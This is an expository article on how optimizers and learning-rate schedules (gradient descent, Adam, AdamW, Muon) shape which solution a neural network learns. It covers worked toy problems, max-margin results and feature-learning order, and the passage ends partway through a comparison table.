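# How optimizers and learning-rate schedules affect which solution a neural network learns

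## What it means for an optimizer to select a solution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples, and a loss function measures how badly it fits. The optimizer is the rule that changes the weights at each step to reduce the loss. The learning rate scales each step, and the schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Engineers choose optimizers and schedules mainly for speed and reliability, but the choice can also affect which network training produces. Researchers have studied this effect for about a decade under the name implicit bias, which means the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

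An optimizer can select among solutions because a large network can usually fit its data in many ways. In a network with a single output, each training example puts one condition on the weights. A network with more weights than examples is called overparameterized, and typically infinitely many settings of its weights meet all the conditions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) starts from the puzzle that gradient-based training tends to find settings that do well on new data, even though most should do badly. Language models are a less clean case. The training runs in *Muown* (2026) processed 20 tokens (word pieces) of text for every parameter, which is far too much to fit perfectly, so for language models, solutions that fit "equally well" are those with the same loss.

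If the loss has a single minimum, every optimizer that converges to it finds the same solution. For example, with one weight w and the loss (w − 3)², they all end at w = 3 and can differ only in how many steps they take. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by contrasting convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped, with the non-convex losses of neural networks. But this depends on there being a single minimum, which convexity doesn't guarantee. A trough with a level floor is also convex, and different optimizers can end at different points along its floor.

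### The update rules

Write θₜ for the list of all weights after step t and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent steps against it:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ, where gₜ = ∇L(θₜ₋₁)

and η is the learning rate. Computing gₜ over the whole dataset at every step is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same rule with gₜ averaged over a small random sample of the data, a minibatch. The number of examples in it is the batch size, and a smaller batch gives a noisier gradient. "Small" is relative: the *Muown* runs used 524,000 tokens per step.

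Momentum replaces the current gradient by a running sum in which old gradients fade:

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + gₜ, and θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η mₜ

Here m₀ = 0, and μ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Gradients that keep pointing the same way build up, while those that keep reversing largely cancel.

Sign descent throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps its sign, +1, −1 or 0, so that every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount:

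θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η sign(gₜ)

Hardly anyone trains large networks with that rule as it stands, but it is a useful simplification of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which became the default for much of deep learning. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

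All operations apply to each weight separately. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of past steps fades from the averages, and Kingma and Ba's defaults are 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on. The hats mark the corrected averages, m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where β₁ and β₂ are raised to the power t.

Because of the division, Adam moves a weight with a steady gradient of 10 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 by about η per step each, while gradient descent moves the first ten thousand times as far as the second. The stability constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero and caps the multiplier on the gradient at η/ε. This matters when gradients are tiny: a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces a step of η/2, and one of 10⁻¹⁰ a step of about η/100. A matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step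 is called a preconditioner. Adam's is diagonal, with one entry per weight, and because it depends on past gradients, Adam is called an adaptive optimizer.

AdamW adds weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights towards zero. One could try to get the same effect by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength. For SGD the two come to the same thing after rescaling λ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that for Adam they don't: the gradient of the penalty goes through the division by √v̂ₜ along with everything else, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less. AdamW takes the shrinking out of the division:

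θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η λ θₜ₋₁

This is the form in common use today. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. The preference for small weights is written into the rule, unlike an implicit bias, and it keeps acting after the network has fitted its data.

All the rules so far treat the weights as one long list. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, designed an optimizer that uses the fact that the weights of a hidden layer form a matrix. Let W be such a matrix, G its gradient and M its momentum, which Muon accumulates as above. Any matrix factors as M = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches along those directions. Muon sets all of these factors to 1:

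Mₜ = μ Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ, and Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η UVᵀ

Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon applies a short matrix iteration that brings the singular values close to 1, typically in five rounds according to *NorMuon* (2025). An optimizer such as Adam still updates the embeddings, output layers and single-number parameters.

A two-by-two example shows how much the steps can differ. Suppose the momentum matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), with singular values 4 and 2. Plain momentum moves the diagonal entries three times as far as the others. Sign descent moves all four entries equally, a step with singular values 2 and 0. Muon's step is the identity matrix, with singular values 1 and 1, so it doesn't change the two off-diagonal entries even though their momentum isn't zero. Three large language models, Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026)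 lists the scaling constants used in each to bring the typical size of Muon's steps close to AdamW's.

Several of these rules solve the same minimization problem with different measures of a step's size. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, look for the step Δ that minimizes g·Δ + (c/2)‖Δ‖², where c is a positive constant. The first term favors steps that lower the loss, and the second penalizes large steps. The best direction depends on the norm used to measure size. With the Euclidean norm, it is the negative gradient. With the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry), it is the direction of sign descent, and Adam reduces to sign descent without its running averages and ε. With the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value), it is −UVᵀ, which is Muon's step without momentum. Bernstein and Newhouse derived the spectral case for Shampoo, an older optimizer,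 and they leave open what exactly the running averages contribute.

In practice η changes during training. Warmup raises it from near zero to its peak, and decay lowers it towards the end. In the *Muown* runs, warmup took the first 2% of training and decay the last 20%, and the rate was constant in between. A schedule is still useful with Adam, even though Adam already rescales its steps. Loshchilov and Hutter got clearly better image classifiers from AdamW when they lowered the rate along a cosine curve than when they kept it fixed.

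### One equation with two unknowns

The smallest overparameterized problem has two weights, a and b, and one training example. The model multiplies its two inputs by a and b and adds the results. The example has input (2, 1) and target 5, so the squared loss is (2a + b − 5)², which is zero at every point on the line 2a + b = 5. Training starts from a = b = 0 and uses very small steps.

The gradient is 2(2a + b − 5) times the vector (2, 1). Only its length changes during training, so gradient descent raises a by two units for every unit of b. It stays on the line a = 2b and stops where 5b = 5, at (2, 1). This path is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so it ends at the solution closest to the origin, which has the smallest Euclidean norm, √5 (about 2.24).

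Both slopes are negative, so sign descent raises both weights at the same rate. It stays on the line a = b and stops where 2a + b = 3a = 5, at (5/3, 5/3). That point is farther from the origin in Euclidean distance, about 2.36, but it has the smallest maximum norm of any solution. If neither weight exceeds some number c, then 2a + b is at most 3c, so c must be at least 5/3. Adam ends at the same point when ε is negligible. The gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, and this factor of two cancels in Adam's division, so the two weights move together whatever β₁ and β₂ are.

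Both solutions fit the training example exactly, and they also agree on any multiple of it. For the input (4, 2), each predicts 10. But for the input (0, 1), gradient descent's solution predicts 1 and sign descent's predicts 5/3, and the data give no reason to prefer either answer.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the loss's curvature. Here it has rows (8, 4) and (4, 2). Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its main directions, are 10 along (2, 1) and 0 along (1, −2). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the line of solutions, along which the weights change but the loss does not. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and a flat minimum is one where the sharpness is low. In this problem the sharpness is 10 everywhere, but in a real network it varies from one minimum to another, so the learning rate can influence where training settles.

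All of this carries over to larger linear regression problems trained with gradient descent. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that whenever gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, it reaches the one nearest its starting point in Euclidean distance, whatever the learning rate. As above, this is because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can't move in any other direction. SGD ends at the same solution, and so does momentum if the weights start at zero.

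The result for sign descent does not generalize to every norm. Steepest descent in a given norm doesn't always find the solution that is smallest in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues tested a case with three weights and two examples, using a norm between the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values. The endpoint depended on the step size, and even as the steps shrank toward zero, it was not the smallest-norm solution. So from an optimizer's norm you can infer that its solution may differ from gradient descent's, but for regression you can't in general infer which solution it will find.

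### What counts as a different solution

The weakest sense is a different set of weights. In a neural network this can mean nothing at all for behaviour. Take a hidden unit that multiplies its input x by 2, replaces negative results by zero (the ReLU activation) and passes the result on with weight 3. Its contribution is 3·max(0, 2x). Change the incoming weight to 20 and the outgoing weight to 0.3, and the contribution is the same for every x. Or swap two hidden units, together with all their connections: the weights sit in different places and the function is untouched. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 such orders. A large distance between two trained networks in weight space is therefore poor evidence that they differ in any way a user could notice. (The rescaled network does have different gradients, so it can drift away from its twin if training goes on.)

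In a stronger sense, two solutions differ if they give different outputs away from the training data, like the predictions of 1 and 5/3 above. Test accuracy catches some of these differences, but two networks can make the same number of errors on different inputs. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports experiments on financial time series in which test losses were statistically indistinguishable, but the optimizer still determined which of the near-optimal functions the network learned.

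A single training run can also move from one such solution to another. In grokking, for example, test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. The weights before and after the rise both fit that data, but they give different answers on new inputs.

The third sense concerns how a network arrives at its outputs. Two programs can compute the same sum of the numbers from 1 to n with different algorithms, one by adding the numbers one at a time and the other by evaluating n(n + 1)/2. Two networks that differ in this way may never be distinguishable from their outputs alone, so researchers have to look at what the hidden units compute. Networks can also run the same algorithm but produce different outputs. The solutions (2, 1) and (5/3, 5/3) both perform two multiplications and an addition, but they use different constants and so disagree on new inputs.

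### Optimizer, architecture or data

An inductive bias is a preference, not required by the data, for some functions over others. Researchers routinely build such biases into architectures. Convolutional layers, for example, make an image network treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. Pascanu and colleagues argue that optimizers have inductive biases too, and that these can change the kind of solution a network learns as well as its accuracy. They say people should design optimizers with the resulting solutions in mind, instead of judging them almost entirely on speed.

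Their argument depends on the difference between functions a network could represent and functions that training can reach. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But some of the weight settings this would take may lie beyond regions where the gradient all but vanishes, leaving an optimizer that follows gradients without a usable signal. If so, what a network can learn depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in ordinary training, and they liken their small demonstrations to thought experiments.

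The opposing view is that architecture and data mostly determine which solution a network learns, and there is good mathematical support for the role of architecture. Vardi's survey covers networks that compute only linear functions, trained as classifiers by the same idealized gradient descent. With fully connected layers, training leads to the same classifier as it would with no hidden layers. With layers that are diagonal matrices, it favours classifiers that rely on few inputs, and with convolutional layers, it favours ones built from few frequencies.

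The two-weight problem shows the same thing. We can keep gradient descent and the single example but write a = u² and b = v², then train u and v from u = v = 0.01. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to its size, and log a rises twice as fast as log b. By the time the model fits the example, a has grown about 25,000-fold and b only about 158-fold, leaving (a, b) near (2.49, 0.016). The prediction on (0, 1) drops from 1 to 0.016, whereas switching from gradient descent to sign descent only moved it from 1 to 5/3.

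It isn't obvious that this counts against the optimizer, though. For very small steps, gradient descent on u and v follows the same path that a and b would take in the original model if the optimizer multiplied their gradients by 4a and 4b. One could describe the change as a new architecture or a new preconditioner, and the trained model would be the same. Pascanu and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own position, since it implies that changing the parameterization could do whatever changing the optimizer does. They don't dispute it, but they answer that some biases are easier to express in one form than the other, and that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can still change the optimizer when the architecture is fixed. Converting a change of optimizer into a change of parameterization is also less straightforward for Adam, whose multipliers depend on past gradients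 as well as the current weights.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a paper on optimizer biases, reports that properties of the dataset also affect which optimizer performs best. The volume hypothesis is more radical. It rejects Vardi's starting premise and holds that most weight settings that fit the data generalize well, whatever optimizer finds them. Pascanu and colleagues also consider the objection that a system should discover good structure from data and experience, without hand-picked biases. They reply that every training setup already has biases, whether or not anyone chose them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the optimizer contributes enough to those biases to be worth engineering.

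It is hard to measure how much the optimizer itself affects the solution, because two runs with different optimizers often differ in something else. By 2017 Adam had a reputation for generalizing worse than SGD with momentum on image classification. Loshchilov and Hutter traced much of the gap to the way software libraries implemented weight decay. Decoupling weight decay from the gradient update reduced Adam's test error by 15% in relative terms, which made it competitive with SGD.

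## Which margin each optimizer maximizes

The two-weight problem above had a squared loss, which reaches zero at finite weights. Classifiers usually train on a loss that stays above zero at any finite weights. This makes linear classifiers easier to analyze, and there are now proofs of which solution gradient descent, Adam and Muon each approach.

A linear classifier labels an input x positive when w·x is above zero and negative when it is below zero. If we flip the sign of every training input whose label is negative, the classifier is right about an example exactly when its score, w·x, is positive. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−score)), so the loss is 0.31 for a score of 1, 0.13 for a score of 2 and 0.00005 for a score of 10. The data are separable if some w gives every example a positive score. Doubling such a w doubles all the scores and lowers all the losses, so no finite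 w minimizes the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps then drives the loss to zero and the length of w to infinity.

Because w and 2w classify every input the same way, the direction w settles into determines which solution training finds. The margin of w is its smallest score on the training data after dividing w by its norm, so it depends on which norm is used. With the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, the margin is the ordinary distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. With the maximum norm, ℓ∞, it is the smallest total change, summed over an input's entries, that would move some training example to the boundary. Different norms can have different max-margin directions, and a single norm occasionally has several.

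### Gradient descent and the ℓ2 margin

Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps of gradient descent

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector, in Euclidean length, that gives every example a score of at least 1. It points in the ℓ2-max-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t, so the first term eventually swamps it. The starting point affects only the remainder. In regression, by contrast, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its start.

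For large scores, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−score), so each example adds its input to the update, multiplied by e^(−score). Suppose w has grown to length g in a direction where one example scores g and another scores 2g. The first example's multiplier is larger by a factor of e^g, which is 2.7 at g = 1 and about 22,000 at g = 10. As w grows, the examples with the smallest scores, known as support vectors, therefore supply nearly all of the gradient. In the limit, w is a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. Only the ℓ2-max-margin direction has that form, which is why gradient descent converges to it. The multipliers also shrink as w grows, so its steps get smaller and its length grows only logarithmically.

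Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss has fallen like 1/t, but the distance to that direction has typically fallen only like 1/log t, so halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. A tiny training loss therefore doesn't show that the direction has settled. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 400th and the 4,000th pass through the data, training error fell from 0.07% to zero and validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory explains this rise, since growing weights make the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. But a gain of 0.2 percentage points in one network is weak evidence that the slowly growing margin helps on new data.

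In small experiments, momentum and minibatches did not change the limit, and a later proof established the same for SGD at any batch size. But when Adam was run on a dataset with one input feature multiplied by 20, the weights still pointed away from the ℓ2-max-margin direction after two million passes.

### Adam, the ℓ∞ margin and the role of ε

When gradients change slowly, Adam moves much like sign descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove that full-batch Adam, which uses the whole dataset at every step, reaches the largest possible ℓ∞ margin. The proof assumes that ε is zero, that β₁ is at most β₂, and that the learning rates shrink to zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite.

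Plain sign descent with the loss e^(−score) approaches the largest possible ℓ∞ margin, γ. In outline, let u be a direction that attains γ, scaled so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value. Every example scores at least γ under u, so a small move along u cuts the loss by a fraction of at least γ per unit moved. Among all moves scaled this way, sign descent picks the one that cuts the loss fastest, so it does at least as well as u. Once its steps add up to S, the loss has shrunk by a factor of at least e^(γS), so every score is at least γS minus a constant. No weight has moved by more than S, so the smallest score divided by the largest weight must approach γ.

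Steepest descent in norms other than the maximum norm also maximizes the margin measured in the norm it uses. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this in the same 2018 paper in which they found no such rule for regression.

Adam can also converge much faster than gradient descent. With a learning rate proportional to t^(−2/3), the bound on the remaining margin gap falls roughly like t^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes about eight times as many steps. With a learning rate proportional to 1/t, the bound falls only like 1/log t, the same rate as for gradient descent.

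Which margin Adam maximizes depends on whether ε is zero. On separable data, the gradients eventually fall below any fixed ε. The denominator √v + ε is then nearly constant, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε. Wang, Meng and colleagues proved in 2021 that adaptive methods with nonzero ε have an ℓ2 bias in a class of neural networks that includes linear models. Their version of Adam had no momentum in the numerator, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026). Zhang and colleagues reply that people seldom run Adam long enough to see the ℓ2 bias.

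Simulations suggest that both sides are right, but about different stages of the same run. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, found that Adam with ε first moves towards maximizing the ℓ∞ margin, then turns towards maximizing the ℓ2 margin once gradients are small relative to ε. They consider the time needed to reach this change unrealistically long at the usual tiny values of ε. That seems right for large models but may not be for toy problems. With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and an ℓ∞ margin of 3, sign descent raises the smallest score by about 0.003 per step, which shrinks the gradient by a factor of a hundred million in about 6,000 steps. Adam takes longer because its averages lag behind, but small networks trained far past a perfect fit can reach the change. ε also affects the late loss spikes covered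 in a later section.

### One example at a time

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is about full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses at scale. SGD keeps its ℓ2 bias whatever the batch size, so one might expect Adam to keep its ℓ∞ bias too. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, show that it need not. Their simplest dataset has four examples, all with positive labels:

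(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4)

Both max-margin problems can be solved by hand. The ℓ2-max-margin direction is (19, 13, 11, 5), which gives the four examples scores of 48, 76, 48 and 48. Dividing this direction by 48 gives 1/4 of the first example plus 1/36 of the third plus 1/64 of the fourth, so the direction is a positive combination of exactly the examples with the smallest score.

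In the ℓ∞ problem, no weight can exceed 1 in absolute value. Three quarters of the first score plus one quarter of the third equals 1.5(w₁ + w₂), which is at most 3, so the smallest score can't exceed 3 either. For the smallest score to equal 3, we must have w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ + w₄ = 1. The fourth score is then at least 3 only if w₃ is at least 0.875. The solutions are therefore (1, 1, c, 1 − c) with c anywhere from 0.875 to 1. The table uses c = 1.

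| | ℓ2 solution (19, 13, 11, 5) | ℓ∞ solution (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the four examples | 48, 76, 48, 48 | 3, 6, 3, 4 |
| ℓ2 margin | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ margin | 2.53 | 3 |
| Score on a new input (3, −4, 0, 0) | 5 | −1 |

Baek and colleagues ran Adam on these four examples. Full-batch Adam approached the ℓ∞ solutions. With one example per step, Adam approached the ℓ2 direction, whether it took the examples in a fixed order, reshuffled them on each pass or drew them at random. They prove the fixed-order result assuming that the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays like t^(−a), with 2/3 < a ≤ 1. The new input (3, −4, 0, 0) scores −1 under every ℓ∞ solution, whatever the value of c, but has a positive score under the ℓ2 direction. Changing only Adam's batch size therefore flips the input's label.

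The difference comes from when Adam squares the gradient. At w = 0 all four examples have the same multiplier, and their inputs add up to (10, 2, 4, −8). Full-batch Adam squares this sum, so it divides each entry by its own absolute value and all four weights move equally far. With one example per step, Adam squares each example's gradient before averaging. Within each example all entries have the same absolute value, so the squares add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30 for every weight. All weights then share one denominator, which changes the step's length but not its direction. With β₂ near 1, a pass over the data moves the weights roughly in the proportions 10 : 2 : 4 : −8, as gradient descent would.

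This dataset is contrived, and the outcome varies on others. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, one-example Adam settled on a direction that was neither max-margin solution but lay closer to the ℓ2 one. Larger batches moved it towards the ℓ∞ solution. On another four-point dataset, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else, one-example Adam kept the ℓ∞ bias. The first example in that dataset is harder than the rest and ends up supplying almost all of the gradient, so it makes almost no difference whether the gradients are squared before or after averaging. For general data, Baek and colleagues analyze a simplified Adam with β₂ close to 1 and find that it maximizes a margin whose norm depends on the data.

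Signum is more robust because it steps in the direction of the sign of the momentum, which averages gradients over steps. If the momentum parameter β is close enough to 1, the average spans whole passes over the data, and its signs nearly match those of the full-batch gradient. Baek and colleagues prove that Signum can then get arbitrarily close to the largest ℓ∞ margin at any batch size. On the four examples above, with one example per step, their formula guarantees a margin within 0.3 of the maximum only for β above about 0.9992. The permitted gap between β and 1 shrinks roughly with the square of the number of batches per pass, so with a thousand batches it is under a millionth. But β = 0.99 was enough in their experiment on random points, so the guarantee probably requires a β much closer to 1 than necessary.

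### Muon and the spectral margin

Muon orthogonalizes matrix updates, so a classifier with a single weight vector is too simple to test it. Fan and colleagues study multiclass linear classifiers, whose weights form a matrix with one row per class. An example's score is now the output for its correct class minus the largest output for any other class. They prove that sign descent and full-batch Adam without ε maximize the margin in the maximum norm over all entries of the matrix. Spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum and with exact orthogonalization, maximizes the margin in the spectral norm. Gronich and Vardi report that a later version of the work also covers Muon with momentum.

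In practice, Muon uses the short approximate iteration mentioned earlier, known as Newton–Schulz. It divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm (the ℓ2 norm of all its entries) plus a small ε, then applies five rounds of a polynomial. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows that on separable binary problems with matrix inputs, this version reaches the Frobenius max margin, as gradient descent does. The cause resembles Adam's. Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the normalized matrix is close to zero, where each round of the polynomial multiplies the singular values by 3.4445. Five rounds multiply them by about 485, so the update is about 485/ε times the gradient and preserves the relative sizes of its singular values instead of making them more equal.

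Gradients must be extremely small to reach this limit. With the default ε of 10⁻⁷, the gradient norm has to be well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used an ε of 0.1, a million times the default. Their theorem is therefore mostly a warning about the limit, and it doesn't show that Muon behaves like gradient descent in ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues' results for ε = 0 may matter more in practice because they don't depend on vanishing gradients. The standard polynomial leaves singular values scattered around 1. For a single example whose input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the ratio of the first diagonal weight to the second is 2 in the Frobenius solution and 1 in the spectral solution. Five rounds of the standard polynomial give a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which maximizes neither margin and puts more weight on the smaller entry.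 Wu and colleagues can recover the spectral margin with a gentler, cubic polynomial if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the step count. Their formula gives 69 rounds at step one million, while practitioners use five. It is an open question whether the standard polynomial can recover the spectral margin with a fixed ε.

### From linear models to networks

The next step up from linear models is a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by a number α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. For example, a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous with L = 2. As with linear models, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing the predicted labels, so the direction of the weights is what matters. The margin is the smallest score after scaling all the weights together to norm 1. Maximizing this margin is equivalent to minimizing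 ½‖θ‖² while keeping every score at 1 or more.

Lyu and Li (2020), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that any direction gradient descent settles into is that of a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of this problem, in the ℓ2 norm. A KKT point meets all the constraints, and the gradient of ½‖θ‖² there is a sum of the gradients of the scores, with coefficients that are never negative and are zero for any example scoring above 1. To first order, no small change can reduce the norm of the weights without pushing some score below 1. In a linear model the problem is convex, so a KKT point always has the largest margin. In a network, a KKT point may not have the largest margin even among nearby solutions.

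A two-weight network shows this. It multiplies its two inputs by u³ and v³, so its score on a single positive training example with input (2, 1) is 2u³ + v³. At norm 1, the weights (1, 0) score 2, which is the largest ℓ2 margin available. The weights (0, 1) score only 1, but they are also a KKT point, because the gradient of the score there, (0, 3), is parallel to the weights. They are a local optimum because a small u adds to the squared norm in proportion to u² but to the score only in proportion to u³. Under gradient descent with very small steps from positive weights, log u and log v grow at rates in the ratio 2u to v. If v starts out more than twice as large as u, the ratio v/u keeps growing and training converges to (0, 1), with half the largest margin. A network that converges to (1, 0) relies on the first input and one that converges to (0, 1) relies on the second, so they classify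 (1, −1) differently. The starting point therefore affects the limit here, unlike in the linear case.

Gronich and Vardi extend the KKT result to Adam and Muon. Adam without ε converges in direction to a KKT point for the ℓ∞ margin. Muon with exact orthogonalization also converges in direction to a KKT point, but its margin is defined by the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices. When Muon trains the hidden matrices and Adam trains the remaining parameters, as is usual, the norm is the larger of two quantities, the ℓ∞ norm of Adam's parameters and the largest spectral norm of Muon's matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Practitioners tune that ratio for speed, but in this theory it also changes which solutions training favors.

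The proof shows that when the learning rate decays, momentum eventually tracks the important parts of the gradient, so each optimizer comes to resemble steepest descent. It assumes infinitely small steps and a learning rate that decays faster than t^(1/L − 1) but still adds up to infinity over time. It also assumes, without proving it, that the direction of the weights converges. The network's output must be smooth in its weights, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLU.

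The experiments tested the prediction on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, with each network trained until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest ℓ2 margin, Signum and Adam with the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon with the largest spectral margin. Ordinary ReLU networks showed the same pattern, even though they seemed to violate the theorem's conditions. This is good evidence that the optimizer's norm affects which solution a nonlinear network learns. But each margin was the largest only among the optimizers compared, and the paper leaves open whether any of these margins improves accuracy on new data.

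### How much of this applies to ordinary training

Separability is the most restrictive condition. In a large body of text, the same words can precede different next words, so a language model can't reach zero training loss, and its weights need not grow to infinity. The max-margin theorems apply best to networks that make many passes over data they can classify perfectly, as image classifiers and small models of arithmetic often do.

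The ℓ∞ theorems for Adam and the spectral-margin theorems for Muon require learning rates that go to zero while their sum goes to infinity, but real schedules stop after a fixed number of steps. Even a schedule that meets this condition can be impractical. With a learning rate of 1/t, the rates add up to only 14.4 after a million steps and about 28 after a trillion. Wu and colleagues' Frobenius result for practical Muon holds at a small constant learning rate, but it also describes the limit of infinite training. That limit can be misleading about finite training. Adam with ε, for example, may head toward one margin throughout any realistic run even though its limit is the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem right to drop ε, but their theorem then describes a phase of training and doesn't establish when that phase ends.

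Batch size, by contrast, matters from the first step. Adam may lose its ℓ∞ behavior at small batch sizes, and some researchers credit that behavior for Adam's success. Baek and colleagues suggest this could help explain why Adam's advantage over SGD is greatest with large batches. They have shown the change in behavior only for linear models, mostly with one example per step, so the explanation is still a guess for large networks.

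Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit, and Soudry and colleagues point out that minimizing the loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights doesn't generally give a max-margin solution. With AdamW, the ℓ∞ norm instead appears as a constraint. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, showed that if AdamW without ε converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping the ℓ∞ norm of the weights at or below 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This bound arises because a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate η per step, while decay pulls it back by ηλ times its size. The two balance when the weight's size reaches 1/λ, which is 10 for the typical λ of 0.1. Getting close to that balance takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 for this λ and a learning rate of 0.0003.

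## Which features are learned first

The max-margin theorems describe where training ends up after a very long time. An optimizer can also change the solution much earlier by changing the order in which the network learns features, which are properties of an input that help predict its label. Suppose two features each predict every training label. A network that learns one of them quickly soon gives most examples a high score. With the logistic loss, raising an example's score from 0 to 5 shrinks its contribution to the gradient about 75-fold, so little gradient remains for learning the other feature.

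The two-weight problem from the first section showed this effect with a = u² and b = v². Under gradient descent, a fitted the example before b had grown much, so the solution relied almost entirely on the first input. Sign descent on u and v raises both at the same rate, so a and b stay equal and training ends at (5/3, 5/3), which uses both inputs.

Simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency to learn simple predictive features first and sometimes to rely on them alone. In work on linear networks, "simple" usually means a strong statistical pattern, but in work on classifiers it often means a feature that a linear rule can use.

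### Strong and weak components

A two-layer linear network computes VUx, where U and V are weight matrices with no activation function between them. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then apart from a constant, the squared loss depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs. The singular value decomposition of that matrix splits the task into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength given by its singular value s. If the starting weights are small and aligned with these directions, each component evolves independently, with one weight u from U and one weight v from V. Each component adds ½(s − uv)² to the loss, so the network has learned it when uv = s.

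Gradient descent with very small steps raises u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product p = uv follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s. Starting from p₀, it reaches s/2 at time ln(s/p₀ − 1)/(2s). The logarithm changes slowly with s, so this time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

In spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, the gradient for U has one singular value of size v(s − uv) for each component, and orthogonalization sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Both u and v then rise at rate 1 regardless of the component's strength, so p grows like t² until it reaches s at a time of about √s. *To Use or not to Use Muon* derives the same two growth laws.

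The table compares components of strength 10 and 1 when every weight starts at 0.01. The last row covers spectral descent with very noisy gradients, explained below. Times can be compared only within a row, because a unit of time means something different under each rule.

| Update | Growth of p | Strength 10 half learned at | Strength 1 half learned at | Progress of weak component when strong one is half learned |
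|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2p(s − p) | 0.58 | 4.61 | 0.03% |
| Spectral descent | 2√p until p = s | 2.23 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Spectral descent, very noisy gradients | √p (s − p), after rescaling time | 0.56 | 1.74 | 8% |

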